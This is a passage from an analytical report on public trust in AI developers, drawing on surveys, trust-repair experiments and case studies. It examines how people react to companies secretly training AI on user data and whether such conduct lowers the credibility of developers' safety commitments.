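| AI's answers (Quinnipiac) | How much of the time people can trust information from AI | 21% most or almost all of the time, 76% some of the time or hardly ever |
| Companies (Pew) | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI "responsibly" | 33% at least some, 59% not too much or none |
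| Personal data (Pew) | Whether more use of AI will make people's personal information more or less secure | 3% more, 71% less |
| Oversight (Pew) | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI "effectively" | 25% at least some, 67% not too much or none |

Differences in how polls counted trust probably explain at least part of why Quinnipiac's March figure for Americans' trust in AI's answers was less than half of NORC's November figure. NORC counted people with "some trust" as trusting, while Quinnipiac grouped people who trusted AI "only some of the time" with those who hardly ever did. Had Quinnipiac counted the "some of the time" group as trusting, its figure would have been 70% instead of 21%. A February YouGov (2026) poll, which asked about trust in AI in general, found that 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. Readers can learn little from a headline that gives one of these figures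 as "trust in AI" without the answer options.

Trust in AI's answers is also a poor measure of trust in developers, since a chatbot can be accurate while the company behind it misuses users' conversations. Questions about companies measure this trust more directly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey conducted with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, not far from Pew's 33%. But "businesses" also includes companies that use another company's model, such as a bank or a supermarket.

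Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured trust in AI companies as a separate category. Its net score is the share of Americans who trust a group to use AI responsibly minus the share who don't. AI companies scored -14, slightly better than large technology companies (-18), news organisations (-22) and social media (-23). Only respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores. Americans therefore distrust AI developers much as they distrust other large institutions, including some that have no chatbot conversations to train on.

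Canadians' trust in companies to protect personal data varies widely by industry. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *2024-2025 Public Opinion Research on Privacy Issues* (2025) reports a telephone survey of 1,500 people in February and March 2025. In that survey, 77% trusted banks to protect the information they shared, compared with 28% for "Big Tech" and 12% for social media companies. Banks also hold very sensitive information, so people evidently don't distrust every company that knows a lot about them.

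None of these questions measures belief in a safety commitment. A respondent who doubts that companies will develop AI "responsibly" may be thinking of dangerous models, lost jobs or her own photos. In June, AIPI (2026), a group that campaigns on AI policy, asked Americans about letting government experts test the most advanced models before release. A respondent could support that policy whether or not she thinks companies keep their promises. To measure credibility, a pollster would have to describe a particular promise, such as withholding a model that fails a test, and ask how likely the company is to keep it.

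### How people feel about training on their data

Privacy is near the top of most lists of worries about AI. According to S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026), 51.3% of American consumers named "risks to my data privacy" as a concern about the future of generative AI. It was the most common answer among more than a dozen, ahead of fraud and job losses. The survey was about trust and privacy, so earlier questions may have prompted respondents to think about privacy.

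However, surveys on broader subjects give a similar ranking. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and 6% expected a positive one. For jobs, 58% expected a negative impact. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

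These questions would also cover hackers, surveillance and a chatbot that repeats somebody's address. Fewer pollsters have asked about training, and their results look wildly different at first:

- In the Canadian telephone survey, 88% were at least somewhat concerned about companies using their personal information to train AI.
- A 2025 survey of 10,000 internet users in Europe and the United States found 59% uncomfortable with their data being used in this way, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Usercentrics, which sells software for managing consent, ran the survey.
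- noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. As the title indicates, 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data.

Much of the difference comes from the questions. Someone who doesn't care either way would not say she wants Meta to have her data, but she might not call herself uncomfortable either. On its general privacy question, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada used a scale from 1 to 7 and counted answers from 3 to 5 as "somewhat" concerned. If it grouped the answers about training in the same way, the 88% includes people who placed themselves below the middle of the scale. A later document gives a more useful breakdown, in which 42% were extremely concerned and 11% were not concerned (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2025).

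Canadians were about as worried about other secondary uses of their data as about AI training. Some 92% were concerned about companies selling or sharing their data, 91% about its use in marketing profiles and 87% about its use in decisions such as those on insurance or loans. Tran and colleagues similarly found that ChatGPT users rated training about the same as other uses of their conversations. People seem to object to reuse in general more than to training in particular. This is consistent with an older survey, summarised in Pew Research Center's *Key findings about Americans and data privacy*, in which most Americans who had heard of AI expected it to lead to unintended uses of their information.

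The German survey deserves some caution because noyb, a privacy group that opposes Meta's training, commissioned it to support a legal argument. Meta relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and noyb wanted to show that users did not reasonably expect the training. Only 7% of users wanted the training, but users can expect something they don't want. Almost 75% had heard of Meta's plans, which arguably helps Meta on the question of expectations.

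#### Willingness to opt out

Cloaked's *How Americans Feel About Sharing Their Data With AI*, a survey of 1,009 American adults, found that more than half had opted out of data collection, tracking or targeted ads. In Canada, 75% had adjusted the privacy settings on a social media account, and 67% had done so for another online account or app.

These figures are far higher than the "negligible number" of opt-outs that OpenAI reported in Canada. Both could be accurate, because anyone who has rejected a cookie banner could truthfully answer yes to Cloaked's survey, while opting out of ChatGPT's training took more effort. Cloaked also sells privacy tools, so it has a commercial interest in a high number. The surveys support the view that many people will refuse when a company asks them plainly, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many would look for a setting that nobody had pointed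 out to them.

### Whether trust has fallen

In Pew surveys from August 2024 and February 2026, 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in companies. In Gallup's surveys, the share who trusted businesses fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but it was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. The trend therefore depends on the starting year, and can appear as a decline since 2025 or as stability or even a small improvement since 2024.

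Gallup found a much larger change among adults under 30. The share with at least some trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. This change is unlikely to be noise, especially since the same age group also became more likely to think that AI does more harm than good.

Pew's overall figure did not change, but the parties diverged. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in companies, whereas the parties had hardly differed two years earlier. Opinions of government oversight changed more. The share lacking confidence rose by 20 percentage points to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the surveys, which is a more likely reason for this shift than anything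 regulators did about AI.

Americans' trust in AI's answers hardly changed between Quinnipiac's April 2025 and March 2026 polls. The share who thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI also hardly changed, and was 76% in 2026. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Across the repeated questions, distrust is high and fairly steady, though it has recently risen among young adults.

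### Comparing countries

The largest international survey is by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, with fieldwork starting in November 2024, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, 66% used AI regularly and 70% thought regulation was necessary, according to a summary in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper.

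The study had about 1,000 respondents per country, so if the global average of 46% counts each country equally, New Zealand affects it as much as India. The figure also measures willingness to trust AI systems, which differs from trusting a company to keep recordings private.

In Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' (2025) *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, people in emerging economies reported more AI training and knowledge than people in advanced ones. They may really know more, but people rated themselves, and a modest expert can score lower than a confident beginner. Similar problems affect questions about trust:

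- People in some countries are readier to agree with a pollster or to choose the ends of a scale.
- The word "trust" can suggest reliability in one language and loyalty in another.
- Surveys that recruit online tend to reach the more educated and urban part of the population in countries where fewer people have internet access.
- A question about "your government" concerns a different government in each country.

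The last problem complicates a widely reported finding from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI statistics. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* reports that Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI less than people in any other country surveyed trusted theirs. Some of that distrust is probably about AI, but Pew's results suggest that much of it is about American politics. The AI Index also compiles other organisations' surveys, including those by Pew and by Melbourne and KPMG, so anyone who cites all three as separate confirmation may be counting the same respondents twice.

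The three results on training data can't be ranked by country either. Canada's 88% and Germany's 7% might reflect nearly identical opinions. Comparing countries would require the same question, answer options and method of recruiting people, and even then a gap of a few points would mean little.

### Why people use AI that they distrust

Americans have used AI more over the past two years, while their distrust has remained high. In Pew surveys that asked the same question, the share who thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day rose from 27% in August 2024 to 36% in February 2026. NORC found that the share who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

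The most recent evidence on whether AI use is still growing is mixed. SurveyMonkey (2026) reports that 40% of American adults used AI daily or weekly in the third quarter of 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. But Annenberg, which surveyed mostly the same people twice, found that the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July. The share fell in every age group, including people over 65, so school holidays can't fully explain the drop. Growth since 2024 is well established, but it may have slowed or paused in 2026.

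The people who use AI and the people who distrust it are often different, which partly explains the apparent contradiction between use and distrust. In NORC's survey, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in AI's information, compared with 20% of people who never used it. Among the half of Americans who don't use chatbots, 54% told Pew that concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason, second only to lack of interest, at 60%.

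Annenberg found that heavy AI users were about as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm privacy and data security (69% versus 68%). Non-users were more likely to expect a very negative impact on privacy, at 51% compared with 39% of heavy users. The groups differed more on AI's overall impact on the country, which 29% of heavy users and 54% of non-users expected to be negative. Heavy users were about a third of the sample, so nearly a quarter of American adults use AI often and expect it to harm privacy.

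#### Usefulness

The simplest explanation is that people find AI useful enough to accept the risk. Of the chatbot users in Pew's survey, 61% thought chatbots helped their productivity and 9% thought they hurt it. Only 36% enjoyed using them a great deal or a fair amount, so the attraction seems to be practical. People can dislike what a company does with their data and still decide, without contradiction, that the time they save matters more. They may also use a chatbot for recipes but not share medical notes with it, a distinction that a survey question about overall use wouldn't capture.

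#### Lack of alternatives

People do not always freely choose to use AI products. In a Pew survey, 63% of employed chatbot users said they used chatbots for tasks at work, where an employer may have chosen the product. Companies have also added AI to services people already used, and 60% of Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

Switching to another chatbot may not help much, since the Stanford comparison found that all six large US developers appeared to train on chats by default. Companies have better options, and S&P Global found that 40% of multinational firms used contracts to limit what their suppliers could collect and train on, compared with 27% of local and national firms. But half of American adults still use no chatbot at all, so a lack of alternatives better explains why people use AI for office work and search than why they ask ChatGPT for personal advice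 at home.

#### Digital resignation

Digital resignation means wanting control over personal data but continuing to use online services because that control feels out of reach. The Canadian survey offers some evidence of this. Two-thirds of respondents did not know where the information they shared online went or how organisations used it, 71% found privacy policies hard to understand, and half often felt tricked or pressured into giving more information than an account seemed to need. Cloaked describes its American respondents as feeling "monitored, powerless, and resigned", and nearly all of them kept using the same apps.

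But many of these respondents had taken steps to protect their privacy, which suggests that their resignation is only partial. Among the Canadians, 78% had refused to give an organisation their personal information, and 52% had deleted or stopped using an account over privacy concerns. Nearly one in three of Cloaked's respondents had given an AI platform a false name or birthday, which is a sensible precaution against some risks but doesn't keep the contents of a chat out of training. People seem to act where they can see something to do, but where the use of their data is invisible, they do nothing or do something that doesn't help.

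#### Weakly held opinions

Annenberg's repeated interviews offer a rough test of whether people worry about privacy mainly when a pollster brings it up. Annenberg correlated the answers the same people gave about four months apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer gave no clue to the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI. Opinions about AI are thus about as stable as people's accounts of their own behaviour, and more stable than one would expect if people were making up answers on the spot.

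Annenberg did not repeat its privacy question, so opinions on privacy could be less stable. People can also hold a stable opinion without caring much about it. For example, someone might say for ten years that she dislikes companies training on her data but never spend five minutes looking for the opt-out setting.

The best-supported of these explanations are AI's usefulness and its spread into work and search. Resignation probably contributes too, particularly for data people have already handed over. The surveys can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for, because the same person may find a chatbot useful, need it for her job and feel her data is already out of her control.

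### Whether hidden data use caused the distrust

The surveys described here show that worry about data and distrust of companies are both widespread, but none shows that undisclosed uses of data caused people to distrust AI companies. The worry and the distrust are probably related, but distrust could just as well come first, since someone who already dislikes technology companies is likely to suspect them of misusing her recordings.

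Pew's survey comes closest to identifying a cause, because non-users named concern about their personal information as a reason for avoiding chatbots. This is useful evidence, though people sometimes misjudge their own reasons. The non-users' concern was also about what might happen, and many may never have heard of Ever, OkCupid or any other actual case. By contrast, most of the Meta users in the German survey knew about the company's plans, but a single survey taken afterwards can't show whether they trusted Meta more before they found out.

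The timing of Pew's two surveys gives little evidence that news about secondary uses of data has a large effect on trust. Between the surveys, LinkedIn was found to have been training on its members' data before updating its terms, Anthropic changed its default, and Meta began using AI chats for advertising, but overall confidence in companies did not change. This doesn't rule out an effect on the people who noticed, because most Americans may have missed all three stories, or something else may have raised confidence by a similar amount. Gallup did record a fall in trust from 2025 to 2026, but the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% over the same period, so worry about jobs could also have contributed. To separate these influences, researchers would have to tell some people about a hidden use and compare them with similar people who had not heard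 about it.

Canada's privacy surveys found that 34% of Canadians were extremely concerned about protecting their privacy in 2014, before chatbots were widely used, and 36% were in early 2025, although the question changed in 2020. Much of the current concern about AI training may therefore be an old suspicion of companies applied to a new use of people's data.

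## What happens to trust when a hidden use is revealed

Very few experiments have tested how people react when they learn that a company secretly trained AI on their data. The most useful related experiments are about a job applicant and targeted advertising, and some of the best evidence on what people do comes from photographers. None of these is quite the same as a company training on private chats.

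### Why a secret purpose looks worse than a leak

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the standard account of trust. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor what that party does. Trust depends partly on how trusting a person is in general, and partly on how far that person believes the other party is competent in the relevant area (ability), wants to do them good (benevolence), and keeps to principles they find acceptable (integrity).

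If hackers stole the clinic note, the woman who recorded it would mainly doubt the voice-notes company's ability, because the company presumably wanted to protect the recording and failed. But if the company chose to train its call-centre model on the note, she would doubt its integrity, especially if it had promised not to, and probably its benevolence too.

The distinction isn't always clear. A company that saves money on security and then conceals a leak for months looks dishonest as well as careless. An engineer might also forget to exclude customers who had opted out. This is a failure of ability, but it has the same result as a broken promise, and customers usually can't tell which happened.

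It matters whether users judge the hidden use to be dishonest or a mistake. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, draw on earlier psychology to explain why one dishonest act outweighs one mistake. People assume that an honest person won't cheat in any situation, while a dishonest person behaves honestly whenever it pays. They therefore treat a single dishonest act as strong evidence of character and a single honest act as weak evidence. They judge competence the other way round, treating one failure as weak evidence because skilled people have bad days, and one excellent result as strong evidence because an unskilled person couldn't have produced it. On this account, years of handling recordings properly would do little to offset secretly using them for training once.

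### Apology, denial and later proof

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues tested this with a filmed job interview. Business and management students played a manager hiring a tax accountant. The recruiter mentioned a report that the applicant had filed an incorrect tax return in her last job, either because she didn't know the tax code well enough or on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

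In a pilot with 71 students, the unproven allegation alone greatly lowered ratings of the applicant's integrity. They fell from 5.11 to 2.14 out of 7 after the report of deliberate misfiling and from 5.32 to 3.51 after the report of ignorance.

In the first main experiment, 200 students rated the applicant after her reply. In the second, another 444 also read a ruling from the state accountancy board that found her guilty or innocent. The table shows average ratings out of 7 without a ruling and after a guilty ruling.

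| Allegation and reply | Integrity, no ruling | Likelihood of hiring, no ruling | Integrity, found guilty | Likelihood of hiring, found guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Ignorance, denial | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate, apology | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Deliberate, denial | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

Without a ruling, an applicant accused of deliberate misfiling did much better by denying it than by apologizing, with a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations for integrity and 0.6 for hiring. When she was accused of not knowing the tax code, an apology worked better, presumably because students could believe that she would learn it.

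Denying deliberate misfiling no longer helped the applicant after a guilty ruling. Students were less willing to hire the applicant who had lied than the one who had apologised, by about 0.8 standard deviations. However, they rated both applicants' integrity equally low, and Kim, Ferrin and colleagues remark that lying did almost no additional harm on most measures.

Students gave an applicant who had made an honest mistake, denied it and was then found guilty 2.62 for integrity, about the same as one who had misfiled on purpose. The ruling used the word "malfeasance", which may have made the mistake sound worse, but students who read the same ruling after an apology gave her 4.60. Her false denial apparently led students to see a failure of ability as a failure of integrity. If the FTC's account is right, this is a good reason to think that OkCupid made things worse for itself by telling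 users that reports about Clarifai were "false".

The students were judging a stranger they had watched for a few minutes, and she hadn't harmed them personally. A chatbot user has a history with the company, and perhaps years of saved conversations they don't want to lose.

#### Replies from companies

Research on companies is less consistent. Fuoli et al. note that crisis-communication scholars have generally recommended apologising, but their own study, *Denial outperforms apology*, found that denial worked better. In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, apology was a "double-edged sword". It seemed more credible than an excuse or a refusal, which helped, but it also had a drawback that the other replies avoided. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six ways of winning customers back and found apology and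 denial the most effective. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi's summary of earlier work on organisations matches the job-applicant study: failures of integrity damage trust more than failures of competence, and apologies repair the damage less well.

Saying nothing is a poor choice in either case. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, in which silence had the weaknesses of both apology and denial. Like an apology, it does not clear the accused party of guilt, and like a denial, it offers no promise to improve.

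Companies accused of a hidden use often admit it but deny that it was a violation. Everalbum and Niantic Spatial, for example, both acknowledged using the data but argued that their terms had allowed it. This reply might persuade people who think small print counts as notice, but the surveys suggest that few people do.

### Advertisements that explain themselves

Targeted advertising is a closer parallel, because it too uses data for a secondary purpose. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, first asked 149 people which of 30 targeting practices they found acceptable. People objected to companies using data from other websites and inferring things about them instead of relying on what they had said.

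In the main experiment, 449 people browsed a list of films and then saw an advertisement for an online bookshop. Some read that the ad was based on their clicks within the same site, some read that it was based on their clicks on other sites, and some got no explanation. Interest in the shop averaged 3.87 out of 7 with no explanation, 3.56 with the same-site explanation and 2.83 with the other-site explanation. Interest was about 0.6 standard deviations lower with the other-site explanation than with none. The small difference between the same-site explanation and none could be due to chance.

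Half of the people who got no explanation had also done their browsing on another site, so the practice itself didn't put people off, at least while they were unaware of it.

Another 348 people saw an advertisement for an art gallery. Telling them that the company had inferred something about them lowered their interest by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with giving no explanation, but telling them that it had used information they stated themselves made no detectable difference.

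Explanations could also help. On two shopping sites for members of loyalty programmes, recommendations drew more clicks when the heading gave an explanation that people find acceptable. On one site, adding "based on your clicks on our site" raised the click rate from about 9% to 10% among 9,079 users. On the other, adding "based on what you've shared with us" raised it from about 8% to 12% among 1,862 users. Spending rose only on the first site. Kim, Barasz and John attribute the benefit to members' existing trust in the companies, but they didn't vary trust in these field experiments, so something else about loyalty programmes could explain it.

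The experiments measured interest in products, which is only loosely related to trust. Someone unsettled by a bookshop's advertisement can lose interest in the shop and still think the company is honest. The explanations were also much more prominent than real ones, which users normally have to click to see.

### Telling people that their data trains AI

Two experiments from 2026 deal with training itself, though neither revealed a hidden use. In Switzerland, 205 people asked a chatbot about upcoming ballots, and researchers then asked them to donate the anonymised conversations to train an open-source model. Wildemann and Ambach (2026) report in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* that 91.7% agreed. Neither a clear label about the model nor a panel of detailed privacy settings detectably changed that share. Because so many people agreed anyway, neither could have raised it much.

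This is far from the 7% of German Meta users who wanted the company to train on their data. The Swiss project was non-commercial, the researchers asked first, and people who explained their choice mentioned helping democracy and research. About half of the participants came through LinkedIn, university networks and the researchers' personal contacts, so they were probably friendlier than average. Even so, people who saw the settings panel were willing to contribute but used it to restrict what the project could do with their data.

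In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to confide in one. Controls for deleting conversations or accounts helped most. Opting out of training helped less, partly because people struggled to understand how it worked. Many also doubted that the controls would do what companies promised. People offered an opt-out also learn that the company may train on their conversations, which could have offset some of the reassurance.

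Smaller studies suggest that people notice privacy issues more once something draws their attention to them. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), students used a chatbot with built-in privacy tools. Four students who hadn't mentioned distrust of chatbot companies beforehand mentioned it afterwards. That is too few to establish a general effect, and they may have given the answer they thought was expected.

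People use stronger language when they discover an actual hidden use. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects social media comments about harm from AI, including one from a person who was "completely horrified" to learn that a platform's partner had trained on two years of posts. Another commenter, who had tried to opt out, complained that the company wanted screenshots proving that its models held their information. Indifferent people don't post such comments, so the collection is useful for understanding the complaints but can't show how common they are.

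Users of AI companions, who have more to lose than most, were less certain in the interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026). Many accepted that training could improve the product but still worried about misuse. Some became more careful about what they shared, while others accepted the risk as a condition of using the service.

### What users did after real revelations

The strongest evidence on behaviour comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures that anyone can use for free. In August 2020, Unsplash released a dataset describing 25,000 nature photos, which companies could use to train commercial AI. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared the photographers in this dataset with others on the site. The database query that picked the photos set no order, so the selection was partly arbitrary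 and the comparison is fairly close to an experiment.

Photographers whose work was in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual. Those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. The drop was almost twice as large for people with several photos in the dataset as for people with one, and larger for professionals than for amateurs. They didn't post less on Instagram, so they seem to have been reacting to Unsplash rather than giving up photography.

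The photographers reacted even though the release was public and the site's licence already allowed commercial use. They might have reacted more strongly if the release had been secret and they had found out later. But Peukert and colleagues also found signs that photographers reacted to AI as an economic threat, which is a different motive from lost trust and wouldn't apply to someone who uses a chatbot for recipes.

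Facebook's users reacted much less to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of them. In a Pew survey that May and June, 26% of American users said they had deleted the Facebook app from their phones in the past year, and 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more. Some had done so before the news broke, and some must have come back. Facebook reported 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada both before and after the scandal.

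Continued use after a scandal is weak evidence that people still trust the company, because leaving can be difficult. A Facebook user would have to persuade her friends to move with her, while a photographer can upload to another site the same afternoon. Chatbots are probably somewhere in between, since switching is easy but a user may lose her saved history.

### Share prices and harm to rivals

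Research on share prices mostly covers security breaches, because they have clear dates and happen often. Kashmiri, Nicol and Hsu (2017) studied 168 other American retailers after hackers stole customer data from Target. These retailers' shares did worse than expected from the market's overall movement, by an amount that depended partly on their size and how similar their products were to Target's.

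*Data Privacy* (Martin, Borah and Palmatier, 2017) examined breaches affecting 414 public companies. Firms lost value after their own breaches and sometimes after a rival's. A more severe breach was worse for the company that suffered it but better for its rivals, perhaps because a minor breach makes people worry about the whole industry, while a very bad one sends customers to competitors.

Investors care about future profits, so a fall in a rival's shares could reflect expected spending on security or new regulation, even if no customer trusts the rival less. Breaches are also mainly failures of ability. A hidden use might spread suspicion further, because competing AI companies have the same reason to want the data. A customer who learns that one company secretly trained on chats can reasonably wonder whether the others did too. This is a guess, since neither study tested it.

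### Whether silence pays

In the advertising experiments, people who learned about tracking across websites lost more than a quarter of their interest in the bookshop, while people who didn't learn about it lost none. A manager could conclude that a company can avoid losing customers by keeping the tracking secret.

It is free only until someone finds out. No experiment described here compares telling people about AI training in advance with letting them discover it later, but the job-applicant study allows a rough calculation. An applicant who had misfiled deliberately and denied it scored 4.45 for hiring if nobody could establish the truth, and 2.82 if the board found her guilty. One who apologised scored 3.57 and 4.07. If the chance of exposure is *p*, denial has the higher expected score when

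4.45(1 − *p*) + 2.82*p* > 3.57(1 − *p*) + 4.07*p*,

which is true when *p* is below about 41%. The calculation combines two separate groups of students, and apologising after an accusation isn't the same as disclosing in advance, so the exact figure means little. But it does suggest that dishonesty can pay even when there is a substantial risk of getting caught.

A company's risk of exposure grows the longer it hides a use of data. If a hidden use has a 10% chance of being revealed each year, the total chance reaches 41% after five years, which is about how long OkCupid's transfer to Clarifai stayed secret. The managers who chose not to disclose the use may have left by then. If the revelation also damages rivals, the company suffers only part of the harm its decision caused.

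A company that thinks only about its own customers over the next few years therefore has a real incentive to stay silent, especially about uses that people would reject if they knew about them. Disclosing an acceptable use did no detectable harm in the bookshop experiment and helped on the loyalty sites, so a company that trains only to improve the product people signed up for may lose little by saying so. Fines, model deletion and better detection would all weaken the incentive to hide objectionable uses, which customers' reactions alone may not do.

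### Repairing trust

Control seems to help if people understand it. The Swiss settings panel made people feel more in control. The deletion controls that Kwesi and colleagues found most popular don't affect models already trained, so they may protect people less than people think. Both studies dealt with people deciding whether to share data, and neither tested whether new controls would win back people who already felt betrayed.

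An apology only partly repairs trust. In the pilot, students' willingness to hire a job applicant fell from 4.84 to 2.00 after an allegation of deliberate misfiling. In the main experiment, an apology brought it back to 3.57, but her integrity rating hardly recovered. A company that apologises for secretly training on user data can therefore expect some customers to stay but still think it dishonest.

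The board's ruling had a much larger effect when it cleared her. Students who heard her deny deliberate misfiling and then read that an independent audit had found nothing gave her 5.30 for integrity, slightly above the 5.11 in the pilot before any accusation. An outside audit might do the same for an AI company that people wrongly suspect of training on their chats. An audit can't clear a company that did train on them, though it could confirm that the company has stopped. The experiment didn't test that situation, and Kim, Ferrin and colleagues list new rules and oversight committees among the responses that still need testing. By the 1995 definition, outside checks may also work partly by making trust less necessary, since customers no longer have to rely on the company's word.

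We can learn very little from the experiments about how long these effects last, because participants usually answered within minutes of hearing the news. Evidence from real events is mixed. Facebook's share price fell by nearly a fifth in the days after the Cambridge Analytica reports but had recovered by mid-May 2018. On Unsplash, the effect grew stronger in later years, as more capable image generators became widely known and photographers could see what their pictures might have helped to build.

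## Whether doubts about data reach safety commitments

A customer who has caught a company secretly using her data may start to doubt its other promises too. Some of an AI developer's most important promises are its safety commitments, which state publicly how it will test, secure, limit or withhold its models. A commitment's credibility is how likely an audience thinks the developer is to keep it. People can find a chatbot useful, or even like the company behind it, and still not believe the company's safety commitments.

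The argument that suspicion spreads from data to safety has four steps:

1. Outsiders can't check most safety commitments, because developers test and secure their models in private.
2. Outsiders therefore judge a developer by the conduct they can see.
3. A hidden use of data becomes visible once somebody exposes it, and it suggests that the developer puts its own advantage ahead of honesty.
4. Such a developer is more likely to break its safety commitments, so people should believe them less.

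Undisclosed uses of data are a reason to doubt a developer's safety commitments only if its conduct with data is a reasonable guide to its conduct on safety. How much doubt is warranted also depends on how often hidden uses are discovered at developers that otherwise keep their word.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an audience is 60% sure that a developer is a "keeper", meaning that it keeps its promises even when doing so is against its interests. Suppose also that hidden uses of data come to light at 5% of keepers and 30% of other developers. Among 1,000 such developers, 600 would be keepers, and 30 of those would be exposed. Of the other 400, 120 would be exposed. Only 30 of the 150 exposed developers are keepers, so when a hidden use surfaces, the audience should be only 20% sure that this developer is one.

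The developer has also promised to withhold any model that fails a particular safety test. Keepers honour such a promise 95% of the time. Other developers honour it 40% of the time, since even an unreliable company sometimes finds it convenient to keep its word. The credibility of the promise is then:

- before the news, 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 40% = 73%
- after the news, 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%

The safety promise has lost 22 percentage points of credibility, although the audience has learned nothing new about the developer's models or tests.

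This calculation assumes that one trait governs how a developer treats both data and safety. If the two are unrelated, the news about data doesn't affect the credibility of the safety promise, which stays at 73%. If the audience thinks there is an even chance that one trait governs both, credibility falls to 62%, halfway between 73% and the figure calculated for a single trait. The news doesn't help the audience decide whether one trait governs both, because a hidden use was equally likely to surface either way.

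Finding a hidden use of data lowers trust much more than finding none raises it. If no hidden use surfaces, the audience should become 67% sure that the developer is the kind that reliably keeps its promises, and the promise's credibility should rise from 73% to about 77%. The rise is small because most unreliable developers also have clean records.

The result also depends on what counts as a hidden use. Honest companies probably bury training in the small print more often than they break an explicit promise. If such small-print uses surface at 15% of the developers that keep their safety commitments, instead of 5%, hearing about one lowers the audience's confidence in the safety promise only to 64%. If every developer did the same thing, confidence would not fall at all. All six developers in the Stanford comparison appeared to train on chats by default, so in 2025 that default did not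 help predict which of them would keep their safety commitments. A false statement to users, like the one the FTC says OkCupid made, would be much more informative.

### Different teams and incentives

One reply to the argument is that different people make decisions about data and about safety. A product team wants more conversations to train on. A safety team looks for dangerous abilities in a model, and many of its members probably took the job because they worry about them. The incentives also differ. A developer benefits from extra training data straight away, and the harm is spread thinly over millions of users. But a model that helped someone attack a hospital could ruin its developer. A developer that is careless about consent could therefore still be careful about dangerous models.

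This reply is partly right, but the two teams usually answer to the same executives, who face the same competitors. The temptation to skip a safety test is also much like the temptation to train on the clinic note. Skipping a test saves time before a launch, outsiders can't see that anyone skipped it, and most of the time nothing terrible follows. The two kinds of conduct therefore seem likely to be linked, but only weakly, so the fall in the example would be well under 22 points.

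Doubts about data use probably do most to weaken trust in safety commitments that are expensive to keep and easy to break unnoticed, such as a promise to devote a certain amount of computing power to safety research. They should matter less for a promise to publish a test report, because anyone can check whether it was published.

### Evidence on how people reason

The size of the effect on real audiences is mostly guesswork. Neither the polls about AI companies nor the experiments on trust and advertising connect a hidden use of data with belief in a safety commitment.

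Two earlier findings make the effect more plausible. Students in the job-applicant study evidently took one dishonest tax return as a sign of how the applicant would behave in a new job, and many of the people Kwesi and colleagues surveyed doubted that privacy controls would work as promised. But those doubts were about privacy promises rather than safety commitments, and a company with thousands of employees doesn't have a single character the way a job applicant does.

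A direct test would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could tell a random group about a real undisclosed use of user data, then ask them how likely the company is to withhold a model that fails a safety test. A second group would answer the same question without being told anything first. A third would first read something equally unflattering but unrelated to data, such as a report that the company overcharged its customers. Researchers would need the third group to tell whether data matters in particular or whether any scandal would have the same effect.

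### How far developers have kept their commitments

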